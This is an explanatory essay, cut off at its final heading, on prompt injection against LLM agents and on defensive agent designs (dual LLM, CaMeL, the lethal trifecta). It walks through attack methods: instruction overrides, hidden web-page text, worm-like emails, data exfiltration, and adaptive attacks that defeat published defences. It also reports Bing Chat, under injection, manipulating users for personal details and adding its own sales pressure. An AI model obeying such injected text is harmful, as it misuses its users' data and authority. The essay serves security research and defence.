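# The thesis that prompt injection is unsolved and that LLM agents must be designed defensively

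## What prompt injection is and where the argument began

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), a model that generates text and that people direct with instructions in ordinary language. An attacker puts instructions in material that the software gives the model to work on, such as an email to summarise, and the model follows them as though they came from the developer or the user. Such material is usually called untrusted content, meaning any text or image that reaches the model and that an attacker could have written or altered. A successful attack can make any LLM mislead its reader, and it can also make an agent, which is an LLM with tools it can choose to use, take actions such as sending email, browsing the web or running commands.

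The software developer Simon Willison (2022) named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022. He has argued ever since that nobody knows a reliable way to stop it, so people who build agents should expect some attacks to succeed and limit the harm a deceived agent can do. Defenders of newer systems answer that trained models and monitors now stop nearly all attacks. The disagreement stems from how applications feed text to a model.

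### Instructions and data in one string

In 2022 OpenAI sold access to its language model GPT-3 through an interface that let other companies' programs send text and receive a continuation. A developer building a translation service could write a fixed instruction to translate the following text from English to French, then have the program add each customer's text after it, a step programmers call concatenation. The day before Willison's post, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that the customer's text could override the developer's instruction. Goodside entered a sentence telling the model to disregard the directions above it and give a mocking phrase as the translation, and GPT-3 returned the phrase. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's instruction that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not obey them, and got the same result.

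Willison argued that this was a security problem because companies were already building products in this way. A variation on Goodside's trick made GPT-3 print the developer's hidden instructions along with the translation. Within days, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten the president and accuse a US senator of being a serial killer.

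The warning failed because it had no special authority. The model processes the developer's instruction, the warning and the customer's text as one sequence of tokens, "glued together", as Willison (2025) puts it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The model may well have learned to give some passages more weight than others, but nothing in the sequence forces it to treat one passage as a command and another as data.

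Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old flaw in programs that query databases using the language SQL. A website that looks up a user might build its query by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the quoted text early, and the database treats the rest of the entry as another command. In Willison's example, that command deletes the whole table of users.

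Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. They write the command once, with a placeholder, as in `select * from users where username = ?`, and pass the visitor's entry separately. The database engine can then treat the entry only as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes this as solving the confusion of data and instructions at its root. But the post mainly warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection raises false hopes of a similar fix for LLMs.

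In 2022 Willison hoped that models could keep instructions separate from data. His post asks for a version of the GPT-3 interface with two kinds of input, the instruction itself and one or more named blocks of data that the model would interpret differently, and admits to having "no idea how feasible this is". A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but text in the input could still override the instruction. Goodside tried wrapping the customer's text in a strict quotation format, and another user, Brian Mastenbrook, found a way around that. Four days after coining the term, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. He still hoped that the companies behind the models would provide a clean separation.

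GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, looked like a step in that direction because it let developers put their instructions in a "system prompt" apart from the user's text. After some experimenting, Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, got past this separation with user text formatted to look like new system instructions. The model was supposed to translate into French but answered in pirate English. On 13 April 2023 Willison wrote in a note added to the original post that a counterpart to parameterised queries now seemed "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on the current architecture of LLMs. This was a judgement about that architecture, not a proof, but it has held up so far. In a 2025 paper on agent security that Willison quotes, Google's Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive concede that current architectures provide no "rigorous separation" between the parts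 of a prompt.

Willison named the flaw but did not discover it, as he points out in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025). The AI security company Preamble had reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

### Who attacks whom

Many people use "prompt injection" for any clever input that makes a chatbot misbehave. Much of that is jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, for instance to obtain instructions for a weapon. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. Even specialists had confused the two. Sander Schulhoff, who ran a large public competition in attacking LLMs,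 wrote in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) that he had long treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, until a discussion with Willison, Goodside and others.

A successful jailbreak mostly embarrasses the company that made the model, whereas prompt injection usually harms the application's own user. Willison observes that developers who confuse the two tend to regard prompt injection as somebody else's problem.

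That is not obvious from Goodside's example, where the person who typed the text also received the odd answer. This is direct injection, and Willison grants that it hardly matters in a translation app. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, document or message without ever using the application, and they reach the model when an innocent person asks it to read that material. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. In a harmless case from early 2023, the academic Mark Riedl put a note to Microsoft's Bing on a personal web page, in white text on a white background, and Bing began describing him as an expert on time travel.

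The same trick becomes dangerous when the model can use tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, imagines an assistant called Marvin that can read and manage its owner's email. To use a tool, a model like Marvin writes a line in an agreed format, and an ordinary program detects the line and carries it out. A stranger could send an email that tells Marvin to "delete all of my emails". When the owner asks for a summary of the latest messages, Marvin reads that email and may mistake the instruction for a request from its owner. If it does, it writes the line that calls the deletion tool. The program then runs the tool with the owner's full authority, so a stranger with no access to the mailbox can get its emails deleted.

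Security engineers have an older name for a program in Marvin's position. They call it a confused deputy, meaning a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. Every component around the model works as intended. The mail server delivers the message and the deletion tool deletes on request, and neither can detect that the request originated with a stranger.

### The first systematic demonstration

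*Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Greshake, Endres and colleagues in Germany, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". It moved the subject from blog posts and tweets to something like a full security analysis. The researchers use "prompt injection" more loosely than Willison does, since they also count a user's attempts to get round content restrictions, but they focus on cases where the user is innocent.

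The attacker Greshake and colleagues consider has no access to the victim's application and needs no control over the model and little technical skill. The attacker can only put text where the application is likely to pick it up, such as a public web page (perhaps one the attacker has pushed up the search rankings), a code repository or an email. Users may even deliver the text themselves by copying a passage from the attacker's site into a chatbot. To escape notice, the attacker can hide the text in an image, encode it, or plant only a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Once the model has taken in the text, they argue, the situation resembles a computer running a stranger's program.

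They grouped the possible harms by what the attacker achieves rather than by technique, so that the categories would still apply when models changed. They demonstrated each kind of harm on at least one system.

| Harm | What the attacker achieves | Where the team demonstrated it |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Obtains personal data, passwords or the contents of chats | Synthetic application, Bing Chat |
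| Fraud | Leads the user to a scam or a false login page | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Spreads malicious links, or spreads the injection itself | Bing Chat (links), synthetic application (the injection) |
| Intrusion | Gains remote or lasting control of the model, or a way into the victim's system | Synthetic application, GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | Makes the answers false, slanted or censored | Bing Chat |
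| Availability | Makes the assistant slow, useless or silent | Bing Chat |

The synthetic application was a chat program that the team built on OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-4. It had mock tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. These tools returned prepared content, so no attack could reach a real system, and the team set the models' randomness to zero to make the runs repeatable. In one demonstration, an incoming email made the program look up its owner's contacts and send them the same malicious message, so the email acted as a computer worm written in ordinary language. In another, an already compromised program collected new instructions from a mock attacker's server before it answered the user. In a third, the program saved part of the attack in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to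 read the last conversation from memory, which put it back under the attacker's control. The team also hid a short comment in a mock Wikipedia page about Albert Einstein, which made the program find and obey a second, longer set of instructions.

These results depend on a mock-up that the attackers wrote themselves. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant built on GPT-4, is stronger evidence because it was a working product with safeguards the team had not designed and could not inspect. Bing Chat could read the open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, so the team put instructions in invisible comments on test pages. In one session, a researcher playing an ordinary user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then began asking about the user's plans and work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name, and later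 it pressed them to follow a link that contained the name in disguised form. The hidden text had told it to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but had not named a technique or topic. In the fraud test, which offered a fake gift card, Bing Chat also added its own sales pressure by saying the offer was limited.

Other pages made Bing Chat give wrong summaries of search results, lean left or right on political questions to suit a described persona, and deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. When told to suppress *The New York Times*, it searched for evidence against the newspaper and cited an article about the paper losing a Twitter badge as proof that it had lost credibility. To disable the assistant, the team gave it endless background work, which often made it time out, or had it corrupt its search terms with look-alike letters. Telling it not to search at all often worked, but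 not consistently.

The most telling observation for the later argument about defences is that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak into the chat window, but complied when the same kind of text came from a web page. Microsoft had apparently filtered users' messages but not web content. An attack encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing text as letters and digits, also worked, although the page included little instruction beyond telling the model to decode it.

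The attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, gave much weaker results. The team placed instructions in a comment inside a software package, and opening the package could add them to the material Copilot used to make suggestions. The attack was possible but very sensitive to context, and it was much less effective in larger programs. How Copilot chose that material was a trade secret, so Greshake and colleagues left open whether the attack was feasible in real use.

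They acknowledge other limits. They planted nothing on the public web, to avoid harming real users, so they ran the Bing Chat tests on local files. Their claim that injections retrieved by a live search would also work rests on reasoning and on anecdotes such as other people's notes to Bing. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins. They did not test whether real users would fall for the persuasion, or measure success rates, which they considered hard to define for a conversation that changes with every reply. They report only that their attack texts often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. The paper therefore shows that these attacks were possible on a major product in 2023 and easy to write, but not how often they would have worked.

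### Two conclusions from the same flaw

Greshake and colleagues reported that effective mitigations were lacking. They compared training models on human feedback to refuse bad requests to a game of whack-a-mole. A separate model could remove instructions from retrieved text, but a model simple enough not to obey the instructions might also be too simple to recognise them when encoded. A supervising model that never read the retrieved text might catch some scams but would probably miss disinformation. They thought that looking for anomalies in a model's internal processing was promising, but still found it "currently hard to imagine a foolproof solution" and called for research into robust defences. All the remedies they discuss aim to make the model resist the attack or to detect it, and none limits what an application may do after it has read untrusted text.

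That further step came chiefly from Willison. In the April 2023 post about Marvin, he assumed that the flaw might have no fix in existing models and considered which parts of an assistant developers could responsibly build anyway. He proposed rules for any LLM that reads untrusted content. The model must not be able to take further actions that an attacker could abuse. If private data might mix with that content, the model may call only services that its developer trusts not to leak data, and it may produce no outbound links or images, since a web address can carry stolen data to whoever owns the site. Willison called these rules "extremely limiting" and conceded that they seemed to forbid most of what people wanted from an assistant, so in the same post he proposed dividing the work between two models, one with the tools and one that reads the untrusted text.

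## The argument that no reliable fix exists

Willison's strict rules for assistants rest on an argument with three premises. He has made the argument piecemeal since 2022, and others have refined it.

1. An LLM enforces no boundary between instructions and data.
2. Any defence inside the model, or made of another model, is therefore statistical. It lowers the chance that an attack succeeds but cannot rule success out.
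3. An attacker searches for whatever gets through.

The conclusion is that such defences give no guarantee, however well they score in tests. They may still be worth having, and some may be much better than others.

### No boundary inside the model

The best-known official case for the first premise is David C's December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). David C argues that an LLM does not inherently distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour instructions or mark some text as data, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

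David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because a team that expects a complete fix may not plan for the attacks that get through. David C would rather treat an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with an LLM they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. An LLM may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C also fears a repeat of the decade of breaches that followed when developers built SQL into much of the web before protecting against injection.

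Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security body OWASP, said at a conference in June 2026 that prompt injection was still unsolved, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

Chat software wraps each passage in role tags, which mark it as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these tags affect the model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from those activations. Since only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier assigned the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning under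 the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's words. In this conversation, the style of the text affected the classification more than the tags did.

This confusion also predicted successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. The study is good evidence that the boundary current models have learned is weak, but it does not show whether better training could produce a stronger one.

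### Whether a model can learn the boundary

Without a built-in boundary between instructions and data, there is no guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions, but this does not prove that a learned boundary must be unreliable. Models learn grammar well without built-in grammar rules, and they might learn to ignore instructions in untrusted text almost as well.

StruQ, a method from researchers at UC Berkeley, has the application pass untrusted text in a separate message type, and the library that assembles the prompt keeps the text from breaking out of it. The model may still follow instructions in that text, so the researchers also train it on examples with simulated injections there. Its successor, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of answers, making the answer to the user's request more likely and the answer to the injection less likely. In one example, the user asks for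 a recipe, and the data contain the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. Training favors the recipe over the answer about yoga. *SecAlign* (2024) states that the method is not a standalone solution.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that the original recipe had taught larger models to ignore whichever instruction came last, even when that was the user's request, because it always placed the simulated injection at the end of the data. They then placed injections at the beginning or the end at random, which raised the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with attacks planted in what the tools return. Its fixed attacks succeeded against the new model, Meta SecAlign, 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the Llama model it was built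 from.

On those figures the model seems to have nearly learned the boundary, but this behaviour failed outside familiar formats. An attack that used the model's internal gradients to search for a working text still succeeded 47.1% of the time on a simpler benchmark, and Chen and colleagues themselves say that prompt injection is not solved. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Heads of Security* that putting one worked example before a school maths problem cut the model's accuracy to 2.0%, against 93.7% for the original Llama. The model often answered one of the examples instead of the question.

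### What the impossibility proofs cover

Several recent papers try to formalize the argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool. Their theorem is that no mechanism working solely inside the model's shared processing can guarantee that these decisions depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how someone has encoded or padded it.

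The proof begins with an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½ (1 − *TV*),

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical, so any overlap makes some errors unavoidable. For single tokens the overlap is obvious, because a word enters the model as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where context has changed those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and support the assumption with measurements on one small model.

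Proponents of this view argue that untrusted text must influence the model's output, since a model that ignored a document could not summarise it. They also argue that training covers only a finite number of the endless ways an attacker can express the same content, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

That last step supports the modest conclusion that training alone cannot provide a guarantee. Pant and colleagues also conclude that the model must fail on some untested wording, but this does not follow, because the model may handle every untested wording correctly. In their own small experiment, two open models refused the harmful request under all five kinds of attack, and only the wording of the replies changed.

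*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it, cannot have all three of these properties: similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts pass unchanged, and every prompt the model receives is safe. Suppose each prompt has a risk score and counts as safe if its score is below some threshold. Safe prompts can come arbitrarily close to a prompt exactly on the threshold. Since the wrapper leaves those safe prompts unchanged, the first property forces it to leave the threshold prompt unchanged too, so the model receives a prompt that does not count as safe.

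The proof is computer-checked and correct, but it covers little of what developers use. The basic theorem guarantees only that some borderline prompts survive the defense. Plainly unsafe prompts are certain to survive only where the risk rises steeply enough near the threshold. The theorem applies only to defenses that treat similar prompts similarly, which excludes filters that block prompts outright. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude trained models, new architectures, checks on outputs and human review from its scope.

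*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses standard cryptographic assumptions to construct LLMs for which no efficient filter can distinguish adversarial prompts from benign ones. No such filter can therefore be safe for every possible model. The result does not establish whether any commercial model resembles the constructed ones.

The theorem of Pant and colleagues also exempts models whose architecture enforces the separation. Their example is ASIDE, which rotates the numerical representation of untrusted tokens so that a word's representation depends on its source. When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, the model almost lost the ability to use tools and completed about 10% of AgentDojo tasks. Their own design changes attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier text, and leaves the representations alone. A small set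 of learned gates controls how strongly each part of the attention mechanism draws on untrusted tokens.

Shilov and colleagues tested the gates with an attack that trains a second model to write injections. Its best success rate was 97% against plain gpt-oss-20b, 85% against a version trained with SecAlign's method and 10% against the gated version. An attacker with full access to the gated model could still succeed 50% of the time, using roughly three times as much computation. The gates reduce the influence of untrusted text but do not eliminate it, and Shilov and colleagues accept that no finite evaluation can establish security. They add that strict separation does not suit every task, because a user may want an agent to follow outside instructions, for example when it installs a software package.

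### Why 99% is a failing grade

In a post of 16 September 2022, Willison argued that the difficulty lies in proving that a defence works. However many tests a developer runs, some unforeseen wording may still work, and the tests must be repeated for each new version of the model. A protection against SQL injection that worked in 99% of cases would only delay an attacker until they found the remaining 1%. Willison has since said more briefly that 99% is a failing grade in security.

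The next day, in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, he addressed the most popular proposed remedy, which was to apply more AI, for instance by having another model inspect the text for attacks. The inspecting model must read the same hostile text, and its developer, like the first model's, can't prove how it will respond. An attacker then has to find wording that gets past both models, which is harder but may well be possible.

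In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison separates moderation, which keeps a model from saying bad things, from security, which keeps an attacker from making it leak data or misuse tools. A filter that misses one case in a hundred can be good enough for moderation, but not for security, because an attacker will look for the case it misses.

Suppose that each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 300.

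Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker who sends slight variations on a failed text will often fail again for the same reason, so 100 attempts may be less likely to succeed than the formula implies. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better. A 1% success rate in a test may also mean that one text in a hundred works nearly every time, and whoever finds that text can send it to every user of the product. The formula shows why small failure rates matter against a persistent attacker, but it cannot be used to predict how long a particular defence will last.

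In June 2025 the security research group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that shows the harm a single missed injection can do. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider could make it leak internal data by emailing an employee, who did not have to click on anything. The researchers got past the classifier Microsoft used to catch such injections, though they also needed gaps in the ordinary software controls around the model. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

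### The attacker moves second

The most thorough test of the third premise came in October 2025 from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers had been testing their defences against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Real attackers are adaptive, meaning they know the defence and change the attack until it works. The researchers attacked 12 published defences this way, ten aimed at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks.

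The researchers used four families of attack, choosing the ones they thought most likely to work against each defence. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal mathematics to decide which tokens to change. Reinforcement learning attacks train a model to write attacks by rewarding it for progress. Search-based attacks keep a pool of candidate texts and have an LLM improve the most promising ones. The fourth family consisted of attacks written by people in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

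| Defence | How it works | Success of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model against harmful output | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to respect a separate data section | Every case tested |
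| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the answer to the user | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 95% |

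Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and about 2% against Meta SecAlign. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time before the attackers took account of how the defence worked, and 95% afterwards. The filters also reduced performance when nobody was attacking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks by itself and 39% with either PIGuard or the Protect AI filter.

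The contestants beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in all of them, while the search attack succeeded in 69% within 800 queries. This comparison favors the humans because it counts hundreds of people as one attacker. But it also shows that a defense can fail even when few attempts succeed. On one challenge that protected GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked.

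### Single defences and large budgets

A defender can object that the test conditions were unrealistic. Nasr and colleagues evaluated each defence in isolation, whereas a careful company would use several. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, the search used the filter's confidence score after every attempt. No one shut the attackers out after repeated failures. David C notes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so a company that monitors failed tool calls has a chance to catch it early.

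On budgets, Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break, and that security research conventionally assumes a well-equipped opponent who knows the design. They accept that some protections, such as encryption, rely on the amount of computation needed to break them. But they argue that needing more computation than current technology can provide is not comparable to needing a day on a cluster of processors. Their query counts support this argument. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

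Nasr and colleagues answer the complaint about isolation less fully. They report that their attacks still got through when they combined several guardrails, but the figures they give are for a model with one added defence. Some of those pairs resisted attack better than either part alone. The search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign alone, 82% with Model Armor added and 64% with PIGuard added, although PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73% to 38%. The choice of model also mattered. The search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken it too, but they did not show this. They also found that the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so more attempts of the same kind do not always help.

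Training might improve if researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. In image recognition, training on attacks had produced real robustness only when they did this. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to prompt injection. During training, an attacking model searched for the strongest injection it could find in 240 attempts, and the defended model then trained on the result. *SecPO* also corrected a flaw in SecAlign's training objective, which keeps the model close to the way its undefended original responds to injected text, even though the original often obeys the injection. SecPO instead uses the original's response to the same text with the injection removed.

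The search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded within 800 attempts on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta SecAlign. The 8.8% figure already accounts for repeated attempts, so it is much stronger evidence of robustness than a low score against fixed attacks. The failure of the defences tested in 2025 therefore does not show that every learned boundary will fail as easily. But the attack still succeeded on about one task in eleven, and a better attack could raise that share.

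Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out a group of defences that includes a system called CaMeL. These systems settle their plan before they read any untrusted text, so the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. However, the researchers warned that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks.

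## Agent designs that assume the model can be deceived

CaMeL and similar systems limit what the model can do once deceived, rather than trying to make it resist injection. David C likewise emphasizes deterministic safeguards, which are limits that ordinary software enforces and that no wording in the model's input can change. The simplest such limit is to withhold one of the agent's capabilities.

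### Withholding a capability

In a June 2025 post, Willison warned against giving one agent what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, the private data gives the attacker something to steal, and the external channel sends it out. If any one is missing, the attacker can't steal data through the agent, even with full control of the model.

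A single tool can give an agent untrusted input, access to private data and a way to publish that data. In May 2025, GitHub's official connector let agents open the user's private repositories, publish changes and read public issues, which anyone can file. Two researchers planted a request in a public issue. When the user asked the agent to look at the issues, it published the names of private repositories.

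An assistant often needs access to private data to be worth having, and untrusted content can reach it by more routes than a developer can easily block. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, therefore calls external communication by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the product much less useful. Companies have usually fixed reported leaks this way. Restricting it still takes care, because data can leave through links and images as well as emails.

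The trifecta describes only data theft. An agent with no outbound channel can still delete its owner's email or corrupt a database. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these harms by widening the third part. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

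Changing state includes deleting a file or making a purchase. If a task needs all three properties, a person must supervise the agent, or the developer must add another reliable check. An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, by running in a test environment without real data, or by sending new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person approves the draft. An agent may also change configuration partway through a task. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

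The rule leaves the developer to decide which systems are sensitive. An agent that reads strangers' text and changes files complies as long as the files are not sensitive, so the rule fails if the developer misjudges them. Meta also warns that a user may approve a harmful action without checking it, and that the rule does not address lesser harms such as misinformation in an answer.

David C quotes the principle, from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Nobody would let a stranger operate their email account, so a model that is reading a stranger's email should not be able to operate the account either. This prevents confused deputy attacks because the model no longer has the authority that the stranger wants to use. Applied to a single model, though, the principle also blocks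 much ordinary work. After reading notes that outsiders can edit, a model could no longer send an email, even if its owner asked it to.

### Sending Bob a document

One way around this difficulty is to divide the work between two models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) discusses an example from the CaMeL paper that shows what this division achieves. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose an attacker can edit the notes.

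An ordinary agent reads the notes itself. If the attacker has added a line telling it to forward other files to an outside address, the agent may obey and use any tool it has to do so.

In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023, a Privileged LLM makes the plan and can use tools but never sees untrusted content. A Quarantined LLM reads that content and has no tools. Between them sits the Controller, a piece of ordinary software that runs the tools and stores the results as variables. It would handle the request like this:

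1. The Controller passes the user's request to the Privileged LLM.
2. The Privileged LLM asks for the meeting notes. The Controller fetches them and stores them as `$VAR1`.
3. The Privileged LLM asks for the document's name and Bob's address from `$VAR1`. The Controller gives the notes to the Quarantined LLM and stores its two answers as `$VAR2` and `$VAR3`.
4. The Privileged LLM asks the Controller to fetch the document called `$VAR2` and email it to `$VAR3`.
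5. The Controller fills in the real values and sends the email.

The Privileged LLM receives the names of the variables but not their contents, so nothing in the notes can add a step to the plan. Willison makes one exception, allowing the Controller to pass on an answer that software can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

The Google DeepMind researchers who built CaMeL pointed out that the attacker's line can still make the Quarantined LLM return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. The Controller then carries out a safe plan but sends the document to the attacker. The attacker could achieve the same result without an injection by replacing Bob's address in the notes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms the weakness in a formal model of such agents. An injection cannot add a tool call, but it can make the Quarantined LLM copy private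 notes into a reply that the agent then sends as planned.

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models and adds a check on the data. The Privileged LLM writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, a simplified plan might be:

```
notes    = get_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined_llm("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
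address  = ask_quarantined_llm("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and records which values each new value depends on. Every value carries tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Here `address` depends on `notes`, which other people can edit, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too.

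Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their tags. One policy might let `send_email` run only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, and otherwise require the user's approval. Another might block sending a document to anyone who lacks permission to read it. Either would stop the automatic delivery to the attacker. But CaMeL checks where the address came from, not whether it is really Bob's, so the user would also have to approve a correct address if it came from a file that someone else could have changed.

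Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and praised it for relying on established security engineering instead of more AI. But "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, says that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

### Six patterns and what they forbid

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) place these ideas within a wider set of designs. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, and ask what useful agents developers can build if they restrict what the agents can do. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

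| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model may not read the results of its actions or act outside a fixed list | Make it choose the wrong item from the list, through the user's prompt |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results may not change the planned list of tool calls | Change what the calls contain, such as the text of an email |
| LLM map-reduce | A model that reads one document may not use tools or affect how others read the rest | Make it misjudge that one document |
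| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not read untrusted content | Change a value in the plan, such as Bob's address |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted content may not add steps to a finished program | Change a value, unless tags and policies catch it, as in CaMeL |
| Context-minimisation | The user's prompt may not remain in view when the model writes its answer | Influence the query that the model made from the prompt |

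A pattern's safety depends on the tools and the data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that commits in advance to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. They prefer a design in which a separate model reads each file and returns only a yes or no, or a category from a set list. An injection in a file can then, at worst, cause that file to be put in the wrong place.

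Restricting the format of an answer is harder when the agent needs more than a category. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing untrusted documentation to a strict description of the functions it covers, with names of at most 30 characters. In a commentary on the paper, also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) wonders whether even 30 characters are safe, since an inventive attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a function name.

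### The cost of planning first

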